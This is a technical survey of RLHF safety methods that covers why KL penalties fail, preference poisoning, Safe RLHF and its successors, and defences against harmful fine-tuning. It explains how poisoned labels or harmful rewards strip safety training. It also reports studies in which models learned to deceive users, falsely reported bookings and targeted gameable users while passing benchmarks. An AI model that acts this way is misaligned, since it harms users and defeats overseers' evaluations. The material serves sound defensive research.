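# Constraining RLHF-style training so that models do not learn from unsafe feedback

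## How feedback training works, and how feedback comes to reward harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it because much of what they want from a model, such as tact or the refusal of dangerous requests, is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is still one stage in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. Training moves the model towards whatever the feedback rewards, so where the feedback rewards harmful answers, the model learns to give them. To prevent this, researchers have proposed adding a separate safety cost to the training objective, changing the model before someone else trains it, and limiting how a training run may change the model.

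### From preferences to a trained model

RLHF usually has three stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces this recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the second stage used about 33,000 prompts and the third 31,000. The model being trained is called the policy because it is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses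 y to a prompt x.

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people choose A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher, and to about 95% if A scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of each choice, summed over all pairs. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores and has no term for what the answers contain.

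The third stage then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of the policy from before this stage, which has usually had some safety training already. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

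Three algorithms dominate the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises or lowers the probability of each sampled answer according to how far its reward is above or below a learned estimate of expected reward, and clips the update to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the learned estimate with the average reward of several answers sampled for the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling, using a loss derived from the same KL-penalised objective.

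### Why the KL penalty is not a safety constraint

Using a KL penalty to keep a model close to a safe reference model does not mathematically guarantee that the model stays safe. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the common view of the penalty, in which the reference model encodes prior knowledge and safe behaviour, and the KL term controls the size of the update. It is easy to infer a guarantee of safety from this view.

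The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Lambert derives it by folding reward and penalty into a single expectation, which turns out to be, up to a constant, −β times the divergence between the policy and one particular distribution. A divergence is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and it cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities. That ratio equals the reference model's ratio multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, uses this relation to explain how a faulty reward promotes the worse of two outputs.

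Suppose a reference model answers a certain dangerous request harmfully 1% of the time and refuses otherwise. If labellers pick the harmful answer over the refusal 73% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn to score it one point higher. The odds of harm start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β).

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Harmful share after training |
|---|---|---|
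| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

No value of β brings the share below the 1% at which it started. The share rises only a little under a heavy penalty but approaches 100% under a light one. Starting from a safer model helps to some extent. If the reference model gives the harmful answer once in a million, the share is about 2% at β = 0.1, but it is 99.8% at β = 0.05. Only a starting probability of exactly zero would prevent the increase, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the optimum can never include an answer that the reference model cannot produce. But language models give some tiny probability to nearly every string of text.

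Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general argument for the case where rewards are 0 or 1. If training starts at the reference model, the divergence can never exceed (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the share of answers that earn the reward at the outset. The probability of any fixed set of bad answers can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. The penalty therefore bounds "how much the policy changes, not the direction of that change". For the example above at β = 0.1, the limit on the change in probability is greater than 1, so it rules nothing out.

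A high β also restricts useful changes, because the penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, including the improvements the developer wants. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that when the reference model is mediocre, a strong penalty limits how good the policy can become, while a weak one lets the policy exploit faults in the reward.

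The strength of the penalty also depends on more than the value of β in a configuration file. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round at β/k. Ten rounds at β = 1 would take the example to 99.6%. In that paper's experiments, however, the resets earned a higher true reward than a low β, so training can proceed differently even when the optimum is the same. Lambert notes that many developers now switch the penalty off when training for mathematical and coding skill.

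### Where unsafe feedback comes from

Unsafe feedback means preferences or rewards that score harmful behaviour above safe behaviour, whether through malice, error or poor design. The simplest case is a preference pair with its label flipped. Random flips weaken a learned preference, but they do not reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels. Suppose labellers prefer the safe answer 90% of the time, and 30% of the labels are then flipped at random. The safe answer still wins 66% of the recorded comparisons, and the learned reward gap shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.7. If the flips are concentrated on one kind of request, a reward model can learn to prefer harmful answers to those requests even when the error rate over the whole dataset is low.

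An attacker may also corrupt the data by flipping existing labels or adding new pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that in DPO with a simple class of policies, each flipped label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount at every stage of training. It also derives a minimum number of flips, which rises the more strongly the clean data pulls away from the attacker's goal. For added pairs, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how many an attacker needs. Yang and colleagues read that work as showing that the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. These results are about idealised models, but they suggest that moving a whole policy takes a good deal of bad data.

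Feedback can also reward harm without any tampering, because the people giving it can mistakenly approve of harmful behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad mark on each conversation instead of a comparison. They collected ratings on the latest version of the model, trained on them, and repeated the cycle until the reward levelled off.

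The experiments used four settings, built from about 128,000 opening prompts. Users talked to a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use, asked an assistant to make a booking when the booking tool had failed without their knowledge, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. When users rewarded bad answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapist encouraged the urges, the booking assistant falsely reported success, the adviser left out the risks, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

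In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users gameable, so that harmful answers could win their approval. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different after this training. Mixing ordinary safety data into each round, up to three quarters of the total, reduced the harm in the therapy setting very little, though it improved the benchmark scores. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant began talking users out of booking.

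Williams and colleagues (2024) studied small models with simulated users, and they concede that the setting with the harmful advice is unrealistic. Their results cannot be used to estimate how often current systems behave this way. But they do show that a safety-trained model learned harmful behavior when feedback rewarded it, even when only a small minority of raters did so. Real feedback goes wrong, they argue, because people like agreement, rate responses before the consequences arrive, do not see everything the model did, and in a few cases mean harm. They add that paid annotators are somewhat harder to game because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it. A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert cites its warm endorsement of a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

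The third source is a reward that measures the wrong thing. Raters who score only helpfulness will rank a useful answer to a dangerous request above a refusal, even if they label honestly. Automatic checks have the same weakness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the human judge, for instance by running the model's code against tests, and code can pass those tests but fail on every input they omit. Earning reward in a way the developer did not intend is called reward hacking. Moya and colleagues show that it can reinforce itself, because wrong answers that pass the check influence the next update in proportion to their share of all passing answers.

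### Harmful fine-tuning, by imitation and by reward

Harmful fine-tuning is further training, deliberate or accidental, that removes a model's safety behaviour. Most of the research concerns companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a threat model in which some fraction of the uploaded data is harmful. The customer may have included it on purpose or may not have checked the data. The fraction may even be zero, because several studies found that harmless data can also weaken safety behaviour. Huang, Hu and colleagues trained a safety-aligned Llama-2 model on a mixture of harmful examples and an ordinary classification task. The share of unsafe answers rose with the share of harmful data, but accuracy on the task hardly changed, so a customer who checked only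 the task would not have noticed the problem.

The survey allows for customers to train models by either imitation or RLHF, and the difference matters for defence. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, requires someone to supply the harmful text, so a provider can search the upload for it. In feedback training with PPO or GRPO, the upload may contain only prompts and a scoring rule, because the model writes the harmful text itself and the reward reinforces it. DPO falls in between because its pairs contain text to search, but a good safety dataset also contains harmful answers, marked as rejected. Whether the data is harmful therefore depends on which answers are marked as preferred.

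Selection by reward can only strengthen what the model already produces. Suppose the earlier model, which gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, is trained with GRPO on eight sampled answers per prompt. In about 92% of groups, all eight answers are safe and earn the same reward, so the group provides no training signal about harm. In a group with one harmful answer, that answer's reward is about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's mean, and each of the others is about 0.4 below it. The model therefore learns harmful behavior slowly at first, then faster as more groups contain both harmful and safe answers. This speed-up comes later if the starting rate is lower and sooner if the groups are larger.

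Lambert also reports experiments in which reinforcement learning matched or beat imitation on the target task and made the model forget less of what it already knew. Training on a reward unrelated to harm may therefore preserve refusals better than imitation would, but training on a reward that favours harm may produce an unsafe model that keeps its other abilities.

The general question is whether constraints on learning can keep a model from becoming harmful when the feedback itself rewards harm. Rosati and colleagues (2024) posed it in *Mitigating Unsafe Feedback with Learning Constraints*. The subject takes its name from that paper, but this account draws on other work, not on the paper's text.

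### What a defender must establish first

The answer depends on who controls the reward, who controls the safety labels (independent judgements of which model responses are harmful), and who controls the training run. Common situations differ on all three.

| Situation | Reward | Safety labels | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with faulty preference labels | Labellers, in effect | Developer, if it collects them separately | Developer |
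| Developer training on users' ratings | Users | Developer | Developer |
| Fine-tuning service | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Model weights that anyone can download | Whoever downloads them | Whoever downloads them | Whoever downloads them |

A defender who controls the reward can repair it, but first has to notice that it needs repair. Moya and colleagues show that when a check passes some wrong answers, the complete training record, including every prompt, response, score and gradient, is the same as it would be if those answers were right. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and the missing information has to come from outside it. This is why safety labels have to be considered separately from control of the reward. A cost model, which scores harm apart from reward, helps only if its labels come from a source that the unsafe feedback has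 not reached.

A penalty, a filter or a safety term in the objective works only while the person running the training leaves it in place. A fine-tuning provider can keep these constraints even when the customer chooses the reward. But someone who has downloaded the weights can set the penalty coefficient β to zero and remove the other constraints, so the defender can only guard against this by changing the model before releasing it.

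## Adding a separate safety constraint to the objective

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added an explicit limit on harm alongside the usual KL penalty. They collected separate judgements of how helpful and how harmful each answer was, trained a scoring model on each set, and trained the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harm score below a threshold. The later constrained methods discussed here all build on this design.

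### Separate labels and a cost with a fixed zero

Ordinary preference labels combine judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. An annotator comparing two replies to "How to become a serial killer" has to decide whether a complete, well-organised answer should beat a refusal. Dai and colleagues had annotators first check each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The annotators then compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

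The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model R. The harm comparisons train a cost model C, whose score rises with harm. Comparisons alone cannot support a threshold. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so "cost below zero" would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues therefore added two terms that use the safety marks:

L_C = −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

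Here y_w is the more harmful answer of the pair, y_l is the less harmful one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The sign s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. A harmful answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss through its sign term, while the same answer with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. On test data, the sign of the cost matched the annotators' mark 96% of the time in the first round of the project and about 85% in the next two.

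### From every answer to the average answer

The training problem is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. The constrained version adds costs with thresholds, and a policy is feasible only if its expected costs stay within those thresholds. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, each action adds a token, and the reward and cost are assigned when the answer is complete.

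Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as maximising the average of R subject to C ≤ 0 for every answer the policy might give. Reinforcement learning works from averages over sampled answers, so it has no straightforward way to enforce a condition on all of them. They replaced the condition with a weaker one:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The number d sets how strict the constraint is. It was 0 in the first round and 3 afterwards, so in later rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

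The Lagrangian method turns this constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. It combines the two scores into R − λC, where the Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative, and alternates between two updates:

1. With λ fixed, PPO adjusts the policy to raise R − λC, subject to the usual KL penalty.
2. With the policy fixed, λ changes by the rule ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(average cost + d), where α is a step size and the average comes from recent answers.

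When the average cost is over the threshold, the bracket is positive and λ grows, so harm counts for more in the next policy update. Once the average cost falls below the threshold, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more again.

### The multiplier in the 1% example

In the earlier example, a reward that favoured the harmful answer by one point raised its share of responses from 1% to 99.6% at β = 0.1. Suppose we add a separate cost function that assigns +1 to the harmful answer and −1 to a refusal. If p is the harmful share, the average cost is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so requiring an average cost of at most −0.9 caps p at 5%.

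*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) explains that for a fixed λ, the best policy has the same form as before, with r − λc in place of the reward. The two costs differ by 2, so the odds of harm are (1/99) · exp((1 − 2λ)/β). Setting these odds to 5/95 gives λ ≈ 0.42.

| λ | Harmful share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 36% |
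| 0.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.42 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.14% |

A developer who fixed the weight in advance would have to guess it precisely, since moving from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the harmful share by a factor of five. The right weight also depends on how bad the reward is. If worse feedback raised the harmful answer's advantage from one point to two, a fixed λ of 0.42 would let the share climb to 99.9%, and holding it at 5% would take a λ of about 0.92. The adaptive rule would keep raising λ to about that value, because the cap on the harmful share depends only on the costs and the threshold, not on the reward.

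### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA-7B. They collected new labels in each round and, from the second round on, added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of answers from the final model, Beaver-v3. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. The team also ran conventional RLHF on first-round answers, using one overall preference per pair. This improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less.

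The fall to 2.45% reflects everything that changed over three rounds, including the new prompts and the stricter threshold. A narrower experiment tested the multiplier by training on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive λ. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same optimum, so a finer search might have closed the gap, but the adaptive rule makes that search unnecessary.

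These experiments test one kind of unsafe feedback, a reward that measures only helpfulness. But the annotators labeled safety honestly. All 70 had passed a screening test, and the researchers checked samples of their work.

A separate constraint can make up for a bad reward only if the safety labels are trustworthy. Suppose someone flips the cost labels in the 1% example, so that harm costs −1 and refusal costs +1. The average cost becomes 1 − 2p, and the same threshold of −0.9 now requires at least 95% of responses to be harmful. The faulty reward already produces 99.6%, so λ falls towards zero and the constraint has no effect. Even with a good reward that scored the refusal one point higher, the flipped costs would raise λ to about 0.88 and push the harmful share up to 95%, whereas training without a constraint would almost eliminate harm. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the related risk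 that someone could use their published data to train a model with the objectives reversed.

### How an average hides harmful answers

When costs can take only two values, a threshold on the average cost directly caps the share of harmful answers. Learned costs vary much more, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". The paper gives the example of two answers with costs of −10 and +5. Their average of −2.5 meets a threshold of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. If every answer had one of these two costs, up to two thirds could be harmful before the average exceeded zero.

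The problem also appeared in training that started from a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made the model no safer, since the constraint was already satisfied.

Rectified policy optimisation addresses this by replacing C with max(C, 0). A safe answer then counts as zero cost, however low its original cost, so it cannot offset a harmful one. In each batch, the algorithm trains on reward alone for safe answers and on reward minus λ times cost for unsafe ones. The weight λ never falls, and it grows with the average rectified cost until it reaches a preset maximum. In the 1% example, a weight of 2 on the rectified cost would cut the harmful share to about one in two million, but not to zero, because no finite penalty removes an answer that the reference model can give.

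Peng and colleagues compared the method with Safe RLHF on two models. The table gives the share of answers judged safe.

| Starting model | Judge | Before training | Safe RLHF | Rectified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Cost model | 44% | 91% | 96% |
| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 24% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Cost model | 42% | 77% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | GPT-4 | 22% | 46% | 69% |

The GPT-4 rows are more informative than the cost model's, because the cost model also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 rated answers to a different set of prompts, so the gap between the two judges may partly reflect harder questions. Even so, it rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe after rectified training. The gain over Safe RLHF did not reduce helpfulness, since the average reward of both models rose slightly under the rectified method and fell under Safe RLHF.

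### Fixed penalties and the quality of the cost model

Rectification can also apply to the average cost. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) subtract λ · max(average cost − threshold, 0) from the average reward and keep λ constant. The penalty is zero once the average cost is within the threshold, so too large a weight does not push the cost below the threshold. In the 1% example, any fixed weight above 0.42 puts the optimum at exactly 5% harm. The developer therefore only needs a large enough weight, which is easier to find than an exact one.

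Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy's average cost stays within ε of the threshold if the weight is on the order of the largest possible reward divided by ε. In practice, they chose a moderate weight by experiment instead of calculating the largest reward. They also state that their constraint holds only on average, so safety compensation remains possible.

Pandit and colleagues also changed the cost model, because they think Safe RLHF's design is faulty. With k answers to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. The comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels and give a safe answer a positive cost just because other answers are safer. They constructed a case where this happens with five answers. They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. One reply told a novelist to call a locksmith because nobody can realistically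 pick a lock without a lockpick, and the model rated it unsafe. They replaced the model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting each tie as half a win, they preferred it 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, it gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but Pandit and colleagues scored these answers with their own cost model. They also changed both the penalty and the cost model, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, and it reduced harm much less than their combined loss. The two groups used different classifiers and data, so it is unclear whether training the cost model on comparisons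 helps or hurts.

### Testing the constraint before release

Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training but does not check that the finished model meets the threshold on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside for a final test. During training they add a margin to the measured cost, based on how much the costs vary, so that the model is likely to pass. They then calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost of its answers to the reserved prompts:

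average cost + t · s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of reserved prompts, and t comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence level. If the bound exceeds the threshold, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose a model's average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. At 90% confidence and a threshold of zero, the model would fail with 1,000 test prompts, because the upper bound on its average cost is just above zero. It would pass with 4,000, because the bound falls to about −0.1. If the costs followed a bell curve, about 48% of the model's answers would still have costs above zero. The guarantee covers only the average, so more test prompts would not reduce that share.

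The developer chooses δ, the maximum chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold. This bound assumes that the average cost over the test prompts is roughly normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that users who rephrase requests to evade detection would break the second assumption. They also trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's sign terms, so nothing in the loss ties a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful answers. A model can therefore pass the test at a threshold of zero and still be unsafe by the annotators' standard.

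With δ set to 10%, they ran 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and saw no failures. That is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. In single runs on Llama 3.2-3B, their method met all five thresholds they tried, from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

### Removing the reward and cost models

Safe RLHF trains three models: the reward model, the cost model and the policy. Du and colleagues reduce this to two by extending DPO. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, which gives a policy π_r that stands in for the reward model. They then rearrange the formula for the best constrained policy so that it expresses the cost in terms of policies. The difference in cost between a more harmful answer y_w and a less harmful answer y_l becomes

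(β/λ) · [log(π_r(y_w)/π(y_w)) − log(π_r(y_l)/π(y_l))]

Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the final policy π directly on the harm comparisons. The loss falls as π makes the more harmful answer less likely, relative to the other answer, than π_r does. A smaller λ requires a smaller change from π_r. In the full algorithm, people mark sampled answers as safe or unsafe after each round, and λ rises or falls with the estimated average cost.

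Du and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the objective and the excess cost both shrink towards zero with more rounds, more safety marks, and comparisons that cover more of the possible answers. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some policy meets the constraint with a margin. It also treats each prompt-answer pair separately, which no neural network does. They tested two simpler versions, one that kept λ fixed at a value from 1 to 4 and one that adjusted λ using Safe RLHF's published cost model instead of people.

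On the Safe RLHF test prompts, the new method beat most of the alternatives but not Beaver-v3. It beat all the alternatives on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its main advantage is that it uses less memory. The fixed-λ version trains on a single GPU, while Safe RLHF does not fit on one. Like Safe RLHF, it depends on honest harm comparisons, because reversing them would train the policy to prefer the more harmful answers.

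### Training when some labels are flipped

A defender who cannot guarantee clean labels may still be able to limit the damage from a bounded number of bad ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes a way to do this for DPO. The paper assumes that an attacker flips at most K of N preference labels. The defender knows an upper limit on K but not which labels are false, and has no clean data to compare against.

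The method relies on a finding from the same researchers' earlier work on attacks that flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount. This is exact for log-linear policies, where the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)). Here ψ is a fixed vector of features of the prompt and answer, and training adjusts only the weights θ. The size of the shift is β times the distance between the two answers' features. It is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label, so the defender can calculate it from corrupted data.

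Before training, Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. Neither method identifies which labels are false.

Yang and colleagues bound the difference between the gradient after trimming and the gradient that ordinary DPO would have on clean data. For any choice of K flips, it is at most

B + Kδ/(N − K)

where δ is the largest shift among the remaining pairs. B is the bias that comes from deleting data, and it is never more than 4βK/N. If training also stays within a limited region around the reference model, the final policy stays within a fixed distance of the clean one, however long training lasts.

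The bound is loose. With 30% of labels flipped and β = 1, the limit on B is 1.2, although the gradient from a single pair can never exceed 2. Ordinary DPO's worst-case bound, the sum of the K largest shifts divided by N, is smaller than the general bound for Trim-K. Yang and colleagues note that their theorem does not rank the methods. The evidence for trimming is therefore mainly experimental.

They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, after flipping 30% of the labels, and measured the KL divergence from the policy that clean labels would have produced. When the flipped labels were on the pairs with the largest shifts, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. The benefit was much smaller against an attack that steered training towards a chosen policy. When both methods included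 a penalty on moving the weights away from the reference, the divergence was 0.118 for Trim-K and 0.130 for ordinary DPO.

Trimming has a drawback when the labels are clean, because the defender deletes K good pairs, and those are the pairs whose answers differ most. Setting K to zero gives ordinary DPO, but the guarantee no longer holds if K is below the true number of flips. In tests on three datasets, the versions with the added penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker could flip 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence sometimes did more damage than the attack. Robust DPO aims to recover the policy that clean labels would have produced, so if honest annotators scored only helpfulness and preferred full answers to dangerous requests, it would preserve that preference.

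## Preparing a model before someone else trains it

A developer who publishes a model's weights, or sells access to training, lets an outsider choose the reward. If the weights are public, the developer has to build any protection into them before release. Researchers designed most of these defences against fine-tuning that teaches a model to imitate harmful examples, and have only recently tested them against harmful rewards.

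### When a defence can act

Huang and colleagues' survey of harmful fine-tuning groups defences by stage. During pre-training, a developer can filter harmful text out of the corpus, which reduces the harmful knowledge that can be recovered later. During alignment, when the model learns to refuse, the developer can change the safety training so that refusals are harder to remove. During fine-tuning, whoever runs the job can limit how far the model drifts or mix in safe examples. After fine-tuning, a provider can try to repair the model, for example by zeroing the weights that contribute most to harmful answers. Only defences from the first two stages can protect weights that anyone can download.

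A defence has two goals. Resistance means that the model stays safe after a substantial amount of harmful training. Stability means that customers who fine-tune the model on harmless tasks get about the same performance as they would without the defence. A model that could not learn anything new would be perfectly resistant, but customers could not fine-tune it for their tasks.

Alignment-stage defences are efficient for a provider with many customers, because it only has to apply them once. But *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) notes that the protection is then fixed, and may fail against longer training or larger updates than the developer prepared for.

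### Making harmful text harder to imitate

RepNoise, Booster, CTRAP and SEAM all act at the alignment stage. In the formulas below, w is the model's weights, f(w) is its loss on refusals of harmful requests, and h(w) is its loss on harmful answers. The loss on a text is low when the model gives that text a high probability. Safety training therefore lowers f, and harmful fine-tuning lowers h.

RepNoise minimises

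f(w) − λh(w) + μg(w)

The first two terms make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. The third, g, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise, to erase information that later training could use. The constants λ and μ set the weight of each term.

Booster simulates the harmful training itself. It minimises

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

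The bracket is the amount by which one harmful training step of length α would reduce the harmful loss. If a step would cut the loss from 4 to 3, the bracket is 1, and Booster tries to bring it towards zero. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, set out the procedure:

1. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that lowers this loss, and compute the gradient again.
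3. Restore the weights.
4. Add λ times the difference between the two gradients to the ordinary safety gradient, and update the model.

For a small step, the bracketed term is roughly α times the length of the harmful gradient, so Booster moves the model to a region where harmful examples produce only small updates. Nguyen and colleagues get almost the same update by looking directly for weights where the harmful loss is flat.

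CTRAP allows the harmful step but makes it ruin the model. It minimises

f(w) + λC(w − α∇h(w))

C is the loss on nonsense replies to ordinary questions, such as answering a simple sum with "error error". CTRAP makes this loss low at the weights that a harmful step would reach, so taking that step makes the model start to produce nonsense. Harmless training should move the weights in other directions without triggering the trap. Huang and colleagues place SEAM in the same family. SEAM trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keep its ordinary abilities, and adds a term that makes harmful updates damage those abilities.

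All four methods defend against someone who trains the model to imitate harmful text. Training on rewards uses the model's own answers instead, so its updates may differ from those the methods simulated.

### How these defences fared against harmful rewards

In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the four defences against reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers, and proposed a new defence, also called TokenBuncher. They measured the harmful score, which is the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier judges unsafe. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, on the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT test. The last column gives results from XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, measured before any harmful training.

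| Defence | Harmful score before training | Harmful score after GRPO | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.75% | 78.59% | 98.4% |
| RepNoise | 1.92% | 75.40% | 44.4% |
| SEAM | 6.07% | 71.88% | 59.6% |
| CTRAP | 0% | 68.69% | 80.0% |
| Booster | 0% | 57.19% | 75.6% |
| TokenBuncher | 0% | 0.32% | 96.0% |

TokenBuncher's 0.32% corresponds to one unsafe answer. Its harmful scores stayed below 2% for all three models and all four reinforcement learning algorithms in the main comparison. Booster's harmful score on the 7B model ranged from 46% to 71%, depending on the algorithm.

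The older defences also failed on stability. The undefended 7B model scored 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Booster reduced this to 69.0% and SEAM to 36.4%, before any further training.

Reinforcement learning on harmful rewards also damaged the model's abilities less than supervised training on harmful examples. Without a defence, the most harmful supervised run on this model scored 68.05% on StrongREJECT, but its GSM8K score fell to 49.4%. Reinforcement learning produced a more harmful model that still scored 89.2% on GSM8K.

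Feng and colleagues, who developed TokenBuncher, ran this comparison themselves. They used the other defences' default settings, and better settings might have improved those defences' results. They also applied Booster and CTRAP to models that already had some safety training, whereas the survey by Huang and colleagues lists both as methods for models without it. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) had also found that defences against supervised fine-tuning were ineffective against reinforcement learning, but that paper proposes a rival defence too.

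### Why low entropy slows training on rewards

TokenBuncher tries to leave a harmful reward with nothing to select, by making the model's answers to a harmful request nearly identical. Entropy measures how much the answers vary:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer.

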